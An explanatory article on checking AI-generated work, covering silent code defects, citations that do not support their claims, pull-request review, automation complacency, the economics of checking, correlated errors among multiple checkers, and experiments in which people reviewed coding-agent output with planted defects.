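# Using AI to check AI work: outside verification and the decline of human review

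## What checking AI work involves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write computer code, summarise research and recommend decisions. Checking that work means looking for errors before anyone relies on it. An automatic test, a second AI system or a person may do the checking. A *reviewer* is a person who decides whether to accept an AI's output. A *checker* is an AI system that examines an output, whether its own or another system's. Two recurring questions are how much assurance a checker adds and what happens to reviewers when the outputs nearly always seem fine.

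### A function that runs, passes and is wrong

Suppose a programmer asks an AI to write code that finds the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number when the list is in order, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length. The AI's code sorts the list and returns the number halfway along it. The programmer tests it on 1, 2, 3 and gets 2, which is correct. But for the numbers from 1 to 10, the code returns 6 instead of 5.5.

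Nothing crashes on the longer list. The function returns a believable number, slightly too high, and whatever program asked for it carries on.

More tests would not necessarily help. Invent with Python, a site of programming exercises, supplies tests for its exercise on writing a median function. One set of these tests shuffles a list of nine numbers a thousand times and checks each time that the median is still 6. A function that mishandles lists of even length passes all thousand because nine is odd, but a single test on a list of ten numbers would reveal the fault.

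An output *runs* if it works without crashing. It *passes* if it satisfies the checks applied to it. It is *correct* if it does what the user needed or, for a factual claim, if it is true. The median function runs on both lists and passes on the odd-length list, but it is not correct. Its fault is a *silent defect*, an error that triggers no visible failure and passes the checks in place. Whether a defect is silent depends on the checks as much as on the code, since the ten-number test would expose this one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people were given a coding agent, an AI that carries out programming tasks largely by itself. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes silently defective and sometimes broken in a way that made the checks fail.

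The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that none remain, a warning repeated in University of Washington lecture slides (2014). The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses an exception he allowed, which is when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. Nobody can try every list of numbers, so a tester has to choose which ones to use. An *independent test* is based on the requirement or on outside evidence, not on the output being tested. For example, a tester working from the definition of the median would try lists of both odd and even length. If the tester instead runs the AI's faulty function on ten numbers and records its answer, 6, as the expected one, the function will always pass that test.

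### Citations that exist and do not support the claim

A citation in an AI-written answer can lead to a real paper that does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited the citations that AI agents attached to their answers on open biomedical questions. One answer, about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, reported efficacy of about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19 and gave an identifier from PubMed, the index of medical literature. The identifier leads to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Of the 4,863 citations in the audit, only 0.7% led nowhere. An AI judge estimated that 15.9% of the rest pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, and a judge from a different model family put the figure at 10.6%.

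Lawyers face the same problem when they check citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) separates fabrication, where the cited authority does not exist, from misrepresentation, where it exists but does not support the point. One court filing accurately referenced a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributed to it a quotation that is not in the opinion. A database lookup will catch most fabrications, but someone has to read the source to catch a misrepresentation.

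*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) scored the citations of 14 AI models on whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the stated facts. GPT-5.4's links always worked and led to a relevant page 93.7% of the time, but the page supported the stated facts only 47.7% of the time. The best model on this last measure, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 76.8%. Some of the failures may reflect strict scoring, since a claim fails if the source doesn't mention it, and a citation at the end of a passage is checked against every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to support. But the gap between working links and supported claims is too wide for this to explain all of it.

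Checking whether a source supports a claim is also different from checking whether the claim is true. The vaccine figure was roughly right although its citation was wrong, and a claim can match its source exactly and still be false because the source is wrong.

All of these checks need an *outside source*, meaning evidence that the AI did not produce, such as a document, a measurement, a reference program or the result of running the code. *Grounding* means tying each claim in an output to an outside source that supports it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers that quote medical guidelines, illustrates how narrow this check has to be. It instructs an AI judge to use only the quoted passage as evidence, not general knowledge, and to give the less generous verdict when it cannot decide between two. Without such rules, a judge could accept the vaccine claim because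 the number is about right, even though the claim still cites the eye study.

### From draft to approval

Programmers have a settled routine for checking work, centred on the pull request. A software project keeps a shared main copy of its code. Anyone who wants to change that code, human or AI, edits a separate copy and then opens a *pull request*, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the main copy. GitHub, a service that hosts code, gathers the description, the changed lines, the results of automatic checks and the discussion in one place, as its *About pull requests* explains. The automatic checks usually include a *test suite*, a collection of short programs that each run part of the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the answer their writer expected. When an AI writes the change, the tests usually run first, then a checker comments, and then a reviewer approves.

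The AI that writes a code change works from the request and the code it has read. It also writes the description that the reviewer sees. If it has misread the request, the description will present the misreading as fact. GitHub's *Application card*, which describes the abilities and limits of the company's Copilot agents, lists additional test suites among the things the coding agent can write, and those tests may rest on the same misreading.

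A passing test suite shows that the code gave the expected answers on the chosen inputs. GitHub advises reviewers of AI-generated code to start by confirming that the code compiles and the tests pass. This order is sensible as long as the reviewer keeps checking after the tests pass.

The problems a checker can find depend on the information it receives. Copilot's review tool gets the changed lines, related context such as the pull request's title and description, and any standing instructions from the project. GitHub says it usually finishes in under 30 seconds. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a process in which several agents examine the change against the whole codebase, each looking for a different class of problem, and a further step tests their findings against what the code does. This takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. Either tool might well catch the median bug,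 because "median" has a standard definition, but neither could be expected to flag a correct median function if the user needed the mean and nobody wrote that down.

GitHub warns that its checker may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and may report problems that do not exist. If a checker posts no findings, the reviewer cannot tell from the page whether the code is sound or the checker missed a defect. The checker may also be the same model that wrote the code. *Self-correction* means a model revising its own answer, with or without outside feedback. Two different models can still have *correlated errors*, meaning they tend to go wrong on the same items, so one fails to catch the other's mistakes.

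By default, the AI reviewers from Anthropic and GitHub only give advice. Anthropic's tool leaves approval to people, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, though the company runs it on nearly every pull request of its own. Since 1 September 2026, GitHub administrators have been able to turn on a setting that counts Copilot's approval towards the number a project requires, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). They can also limit the setting to particular files. Where it is on and the project requires only one approval, a change can meet the requirement without any person having read it.

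A reviewer can know things that aren't in the pull request, such as what the software is for or what the person who asked for the change really wanted, but doesn't have to use that knowledge. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) points out that programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand must understand it first to make any progress. A reviewer doesn't have to understand an AI's change that has already passed its tests, and can approve it while wrongly believing that they do.

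Reviewers of human work rely partly on what they know about the author. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who gave less weight to the author's track record and knowledge of the relevant part of the system when an AI had written the change. They relied instead on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI and on whether the change was small.

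Other fields have looser versions of this routine. Legal citechecking covers both the form of a citation and whether the source supports the claim. In medicine, the reviewer is often a single clinician who reads the software's recommendation and decides on the spot.

### How reviewers come to check less

*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has been reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. In programming, practitioners were the first to warn of it. The consultancy Thoughtworks cautioned in *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2024) that a few good experiences with an assistant make it tempting to be less vigilant.

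*Automation bias* occurs in a particular decision, when a person accepts an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence or misses something the system failed to flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, who call the first a *commission error* and the second an *omission error*. A reviewer makes a commission error by applying a checker's mistaken fix to a working median function, and an omission error by merging the faulty function because the checker posted no comment.

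Omission errors are easy to underrate because the system has not given any false information. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured how software alerts affected prescribing errors. Errors fell by 58.8% when the software was correct and rose by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When it failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without the software, so a check that misses an error can leave people worse off than no check.

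*Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt or task they have encountered many times. Copilot's command-line tool, for instance, asks permission before it modifies a file or runs a command. Repetition alone can lead a user to approve the fiftieth request of the day without reading it, even if the user has no view on whether the tool is reliable.

Fatigue and complacency often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. Only the first of these conditions depends on the system's record. Tired reviewers will miss errors even when a system is unreliable, and reviewers can be complacent without being tired.

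Some people check less because they have decided to. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and many said they matched their effort to the stakes and the time available. One checked the system's work closely at first, then chose to hand the task over once it was doing well. That can be a sound decision if an error would do little harm and be easy to undo. But another participant admitted that on busy days the lapse in checking might go unnoticed, and a third associated it with tiredness and slouching. A fourth started paying attention again only after finding that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

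A quick approval looks much the same whatever its cause, and its speed does not show whether an error got through. To find out, researchers insert known errors, called *planted errors*, and measure whether anyone catches them. They can also begin to tell complacency from fatigue by planting the same error after a long run of good outputs and after a short one, with reviewers equally rested.

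## Why success weakens review, and why shared errors survive a second check

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Long before AI wrote code, industrial plants had operators watch over dependable control systems in case something went wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that designers were asking these operators to do something people cannot do. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore install an alarm, but someone has to notice if the alarm fails, and operators will not watch it closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A common remedy was to make operators keep a written log, so that they had to look at the instruments. Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy down a number without taking it in. A reviewer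 can likewise click a required approval button without paying attention.

Boredom is only part of the difficulty. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the operator cannot follow each step and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is a poor basis for overruling the computer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", but that is too strong for work that is much easier to check than to produce.

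She also worried that later operators would be less skilled. The first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand and could draw on that experience in an emergency, but their successors would not have it. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for a similar idea, assuming that workers gain skill by dealing with an AI's failures and lose it when they leave the work to the AI. To keep their skill from declining, they must stay engaged in at least γ/(φπ + γ) of cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much workers learn from a failure and γ is how fast skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, that share is 50% when the AI fails in one case in ten, and 91% when it fails in one in a hundred. The ratio of ten is only an illustration, and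 the required share is lower if people also learn from checking correct outputs.

Some automatic controllers hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The faulty median function fails in a way that is hard to notice.

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency by how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete for it, people check a system with a good record less often because it seems to need less checking. Skipping a check usually has no visible consequence, which makes it easier to skip the next one. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not cure it. Their account also covers people who look at evidence that the system is wrong but fail to take it in.

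A reviewer with nothing else to do should stay fairly alert if attention lapses because other tasks compete for it, but should drift anyway if it lapses because of a long wait for something to happen, as with the half-hour limit. A programmer with a queue of similar pull requests and their own deadline is exposed to both causes.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers who keep checking also miss more errors when errors are rare. The evidence comes mainly from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets missed rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of cancer screening.

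Searchers might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects (lower *sensitivity*) or because they demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm (a stricter *criterion*). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, since the less precise studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. But the direction of the shift is well established, and professional searchers showed no reliable difference from novices.

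Raising the threshold is sensible up to a point. If hardly any bags contain a weapon, most suspicious shapes are harmless, and a screener who demands more evidence will raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the few real weapons. People may also stop searching sooner, and in some experiments they got into the habit of pressing the "absent" button.

Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI work seldom learn whether each approval was right, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. But they also see a long series of approved outputs cause no visible trouble and could easily take that as confirmation, so studies of baggage images can't settle whether the effect is weaker for them.

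The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only one change, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

If miss rates rise as they did in the 2005 experiment, they only partly offset the benefit of a more accurate AI. Targets in that experiment became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose only four-fold, so far fewer targets got through in total. The offset is larger for very rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item and found that detection fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared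 in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports. At those rates, almost as many copies of an item found in 0.1% of bags would get through as of an item found in 1%. In 10,000 bags, players would miss about 7 of the 10 copies of the rarer item and about 8 of the 100 copies of the more common one.

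A code reviewer is in a similar position if defects are fairly common overall but each kind is very rare. Unlike someone scanning an image, however, the reviewer has no list of targets and has to work out what the code does. These experiments therefore suggest the direction of the effect on reviewers but give little idea of its size.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking less can also be a deliberate choice, and a simple rule describes when it is a good one. Let p be the chance that an output contains an error, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss avoided by finding it, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

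p × d × L > c

Suppose an undetected error costs $2,000, and a check costs $20 of a reviewer's time and finds half of all errors. When an error is present, the check saves $1,000 on average, so checking pays as long as the probability of an error is above 20/1,000, or 2%.

Whether checking is worth the reviewer's effort depends on who bears the loss. If the reviewer bears only $200 of the $2,000, it is worthwhile only when p is above 20%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that in software, skimming becomes rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. If an employer tried to encourage checking by paying a bonus for each correct final output, a reviewer who approved everything would still collect it nearly every time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when pay depends only on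 accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. With the figures above, the bonus would have to exceed $400 per output if the AI were wrong 10% of the time, $4,000 at 1% and $40,000 at 0.1%.

The rule treats d and c as fixed, but a reviewer can choose how hard to look. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models that choice, assuming that conspicuous errors take little effort to find and that deeper checks, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert, take increasing effort. Reviewers also have limited attention. In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) summarises research suggesting that code reviewers gain little after an hour and are rarely effective above 400 lines an hour. A change of 2,000 lines would then need five sessions, and Depierre guesses that most people can manage two a day. The research covered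 people reviewing other people's code, and AI code may be harder to review. Spinellis argues that a reviewer can often catch a colleague's slip because the two think differently, whereas an AI's faulty code tends to look plausible to everyone.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a careful reviewer should keep looking for a defect. Suppose a defect takes five minutes on average to find, and each further minute is equally likely to reveal one that is still there. Repairing it takes 10 minutes now, while dealing with it later takes 600, so finding it saves 590 minutes. Another minute of review is worthwhile as long as the chance that a defect remains is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. The reviewer should therefore stop at 0.85% whether the AI was wrong 10% of the time or 2%. A better AI shortens the review but doesn't lower the chance that a defect remains afterward, unless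 the AI's error rate is already below 0.85% and no review is worthwhile. Making defects easier to find does lower that chance, because the reviewer should then stop at a lower percentage.

That calculation assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find the defect. It fails for errors that the reviewer's method cannot reveal, such as a misreading of the request that nobody wrote down.

### What a clean record proves

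A reviewer using the cost rule has to estimate p, usually from the AI's record. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has not happened yet. After n clean outputs and no errors, it puts the chance of an error in the next output at 1/(n + 2), as if the record also contained one error and one more clean output. After 49 clean outputs, the estimate is 1/51, just below 2%, and a reviewer who followed the cost rule with the figures above would stop checking.

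Yet 49 clean outputs are weak evidence that an AI is reliable. An AI that is wrong 5.9% of the time has a 5% chance of producing 49 correct outputs in a row, so the record is compatible with an error rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level. If the reviewer can't see half of all errors, the 5.9% limit applies only to visible errors, and the true rate could be about 12%. If a hundred reviewers each used an AI that made a visible error in 5% of its outputs, about eight would find nothing wrong in their first 49.

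The reviewer has also misapplied the rule. If checks find only half of all errors, 49 checks that find nothing are evidence only about the errors that checks can find. A check costs $20 and finding an error saves $2,000, so checking is worthwhile as long as more than 1% of outputs contain a detectable error. Laplace's estimate of that rate falls below 1% only after 99 clean checks. The reviewer stopped at 49 because they assumed that outputs were free of errors when the checks found none.

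Becoming confident that the error rate is low takes even longer. As Lijo notes, the number of clean audits needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a given level is about three divided by that level. For 2%, the exact number is 149 if the audits find every error, and about 300 if they find half.

Few reviewers need 95% confidence before they change a routine, but they do need to consider that one possible mistake is much more expensive than the other. An unnecessary check wastes at most $20, while skipping a worthwhile one loses an average of $39 per output if the AI is wrong 5.9% of the time and about $100 if it is wrong 12% of the time. Lijo's model has the same imbalance. Someone who thinks a fairly unreliable AI is ten times better than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall after dealing with the extra defects, compared with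 a loss of about 7 minutes for someone who thinks it is ten times worse.

Checking an output also provides information about future outputs, a benefit the cost rule leaves out. Reviewers who overestimate the error rate will keep checking, find little and gradually correct themselves. Reviewers who underestimate it will stop checking, and from then on they learn only about failures that are visible without a check. They don't see silent defects, so nothing corrects their estimate, and it may even fall further. A reviewer who approves another 151 outputs unread and counts them as clean will have a record of 200 outputs and an estimate of 0.5%, although only 49 were checked. If the supplier then updates the AI or the tasks become harder, the error rate can rise without any change in what the reviewer sees.

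Checking a random sample still provides some information about errors. Checking one output in ten costs an average of $2 per output. If each check finds half of the errors it could encounter, the sample catches only 5% of all errors, so it is mainly useful for measuring the error rate. Suppose that rate rises to 6%, and the check can detect half of those errors. Each check then has a 3% chance of finding an error, and it takes about 100 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. By then the AI will have produced 1,000 outputs, about 60 of them wrong. A larger sample would still miss the errors that the check cannot detect. For the same money, the reviewer could spend $200 on a thorough check of one output in a hundred, using outside sources that the ordinary check does not consult.

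The opposite mistake is to keep checking as much when error rates really have fallen. If an AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, checking 1,000 outputs costs $20,000 and prevents about $5,000 of losses. It is then better to check less and spend the time on riskier work. In Lijo's example, an AI drafted 140 short financial briefs, and a comparison with company filings found no errors. That limits the error rate to about 2.1% with 95% confidence. A full check was worth its cost only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the review could safely have stopped. That confidence came from comparing every brief with an outside source, and the reviewer in the 49-output example had no similar evidence.

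Even a true fall in the error rate may not reduce total harm. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Because each approval is safer than before, the cost rule, which applies to one output at a time, would still favour checking each one less. But anyone responsible for the total has more harm to deal with and no more reviewers. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, suggests that as errors become rare, checking matters less for catching them and more for keeping trust at the right level. Field evidence from review logs and surveys would be needed to show whether people who check less at work have reasoned in any of these ways.

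### Adding a second checker

If people cannot keep up, an obvious response is to add AI checkers, which do not get bored. The checkers help less if they miss the same errors.

Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong and a checker misses 20% of errors. After one check, 2% of outputs are still wrong. If a second checker also misses 20%, independently of the first, it leaves 20% of that 2%, or 0.4%. Now suppose every checker misses the same half of the errors. These make up 5% of all outputs, and adding more checkers won't remove them. Of the other 5%, one check leaves 1% and two leave 0.2%, so in total 6% of outputs are still wrong after one check and 5.2% after two.

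In this second case each checker misses 60% of all errors, so the checkers are less capable as well as correlated. A fairer comparison keeps each checker's overall miss rate at 20% and changes only the overlap. If every checker misses the same tenth of errors, and each independently misses about 11% of the rest, one checker again leaves 2%, but two leave 1.1%, nearly three times what two fully independent checkers would leave.

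| Outputs still wrong | No overlap | One error in ten missed by all | Half of errors missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One checker | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Two checkers | 0.4% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Three checkers | 0.08% | 1.01% | 5.04% |
| Floor | 0% | 1% | 5% |

A buyer could easily mistake the last column for the first. If a company tests a checker only on planted errors of the visible kind, it will measure a miss rate of 20% when the true rate is 60%. Testing each checker separately also can't reveal how many errors both miss. For that, the company needs to measure how often the second checker misses an error that the first has already missed. That rate is 20% if the checkers are independent and 87% if half of the errors are invisible to both.

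Extra checkers also raise false alarms. If each checker independently flags 5% of good outputs by mistake, adding a second one produces about four more false alarms per hundred outputs. When half of the errors are invisible, the second checker removes less than one error per hundred outputs. Someone has to deal with the false alarms, and may start to dismiss them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to verify AI can make the amount of verified work appear stable while shared errors grow. An organisation that reports the share of outputs checked would see an improvement even if the same defects were getting through. Researchers have directly measured how strongly language models' errors overlap.

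### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of whether people working separately make different mistakes is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It tested an assumption behind *N-version programming*, a method engineers had proposed in which several teams write the same program independently and a computer takes the majority answer. The assumption is that the versions fail independently, which would make the chance of two failing on the same input tiny.

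Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from one specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests.

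Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two tests. Particular pairs could exceed chance by far more. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times, so by chance they would have failed together about twice, but they did so on 325 tests.

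The programmers had independently made similar mistakes. The specification called for comparing angles, but four programmers compared their cosines, which is mathematically equivalent but gives different results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which is in the middle. Knight and Leveson did not think unclear instructions were to blame. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing does this, the errors in tested work will overlap more than the errors in first drafts.

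The experiment used one fairly small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and its authors said that the result might not generalize. They later answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They did not conclude that extra versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a partial replication by Hatton, who also found that failures were not independent. Hatton later showed that several versions can still improve reliability in practice, although the gain is smaller than the independence formula predicts.

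Cost used to keep most projects from writing several versions of the same program. AI has made this cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) presents a method for testing whether the versions fail independently and applies it to twelve models and 224 problems. The versions may well share some failures, because language models learn from much of the same text, and programmers who share training and reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way.

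### Knowing the right answer

To count failures, Knight and Leveson needed correct answers to a million test cases, far too many to work out by hand. They took the answers from a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier project. They acknowledged that all 28 programs might share a fault, though they thought it very unlikely. Software testers call a source of correct answers an *oracle*, and the difficulty of finding a trustworthy one the *oracle problem*.

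Some engineers had proposed writing two versions of a program and treating an answer as correct whenever they agreed. Two earlier experiments did this, so they would have counted a wrong answer as correct if both versions gave it. Asking a second AI for a test's expected answer carries the same risk.

A tester who doesn't know the exact answer can sometimes still find an error by checking how answers should relate to each other. Shuffling a list should not change its median, and adding 10 to every number should raise the median by 10. The faulty median function passes both tests on the numbers from 1 to 10. Reversing the sign of every number should also reverse the sign of the median, but the function returns 6 for the original list and −5 for the negative one. The tester can see that something is wrong without knowing that the right answer for the original list is 5.5. But someone has to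 think of the right relation to test, and a function can satisfy many relations and still be wrong.

Even a perfect oracle can check a program only on the inputs that someone tries. A function that takes ten whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10²⁰ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need over 3,000 years to try them all. Testers therefore try only a sample, and a faulty program can pass every test in it. In one of the faults in the 1986 experiment, the programmer had written *i* instead of *j*. That fault caused 1,297 failures in a million tests, so a program with no other faults had a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests. Even the least reliable program, which failed on nearly 1% of inputs, had about a one in seven chance of passing.

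Statistical testing is impractical for confirming very low failure rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that such testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They argued that combining several versions does not solve the problem, because no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

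Some results are far easier to check than to produce. Finding the factors of a large number can take enormous effort, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together. An input that makes a program fail may also be hard to find, but anyone who has it can confirm the failure by running the program. Claims that something is absent are seldom this easy to check. A reader can confirm that a quotation appears in a document by searching for it, but has to read the whole document to confirm that a summary leaves out nothing important. A claim that code contains no security flaws is even harder to check, because someone who reads every line may still not recognise a flaw.

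How hard an answer is to check affects whether people check it at all. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. An AI that supplies an exact passage with each claim, or a short input that demonstrates each bug, therefore reduces the effort of checking, c, and gives the reviewer more reason to check.

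Formal proof goes furthest in this direction. An AI may need a long search to find a proof that a program meets its specification for all possible inputs, but a small proof-checking program can then verify every step. The reviewer no longer has to read the code but still has to read the specification, because the proof covers only what is written there.

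## Experiments on people reviewing work with planted errors

To measure how often people miss errors, researchers have to know where the errors are. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), an early experiment on how well people monitor reliable automation, met this condition with a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Occasionally the system failed to correct a fault, and the participant had to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

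People caught roughly a third of the steady system's failures and roughly four-fifths of the changeable one's. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures however reliable the system was, which fits the view that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention.

Anyone who looked at those gauges at the right moment could see the fault. Several recent experiments have planted silent defects in code, which are harder to see even when someone is looking straight at them.

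### A refund that disappears

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote a function for every task. The code was correct in two tasks, had hidden defects in two and was visibly broken in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Before moving on, they had to get the code to pass a set of automatic checks. The researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

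One task was to work out what each member of a club owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations and left them out too. A member who paid $50 and was fully refunded should have a total of zero, but the code gave $50. Rerunning the task's example might not expose the error, and testing a cancelled charge would not, because the code handled those correctly. To find it, someone had to test a refund or read the line that dealt with refunds.

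Nine of the 12 people given this defect fixed it, which made it the easiest of the six. The hardest, which only one person in 12 fixed, was in a function that merged overlapping class bookings for the same room. The function also merged classes that ran back to back, because the agent had written "less than or equal to" where the task needed "less than".

Across all six tasks, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers used the logs to work out how far participants got with each defect.

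| Where the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Further checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Participant tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not realise | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

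In all but six cases, the participant did some checking beyond what the study required, so few of the failures came from a lack of checking. More often, in 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a risk specific to the task. Some left that testing to the agent too. One copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write the tests, which the participant then ran. By contrast, a participant who noticed that the supplied example did not mix capital and small letters tested that requirement and found that the code failed.

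People who missed a defect rarely suspected that they had. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who rated themselves higher than others did had not necessarily checked more.

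Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of looking would have prevented the failures. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks they got right (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye tracking nor heart-rate measurements reliably distinguished the successes from the failures.

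Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The six tasks came in two rounds of three, and after the first round the participants saw how their solutions had done. The proportion of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They were no more likely to do extra checks (about 91% in each round), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Practice and suspicion may each account for some of this improvement. One participant who had expected three successes and got two concluded that "there might be a trap". Reviewers at work seldom get such prompt feedback on their mistakes, so the first-round figure probably better reflects unprompted checking. Average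 confidence hardly changed after this feedback, moving from 4.17 to 4.09.

### After a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, people said that obvious AI mistakes had jolted them into paying attention. The researchers used the visibly broken tasks to look for this effect and, on the whole, did not find it. Participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether the defect came before or after the broken task in the same round.

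Participants seemed more likely to fix a silent defect when it came immediately after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 in that case, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This might mean that a single correct task is enough to make reviewers less vigilant again.

However, the 1 of 11 comes from only six people, and they did not all face the same defects as the comparison group. According to the researchers' main test, a gap this large would turn up nearly 5% of the time even if timing made no difference. The result held after they adjusted for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

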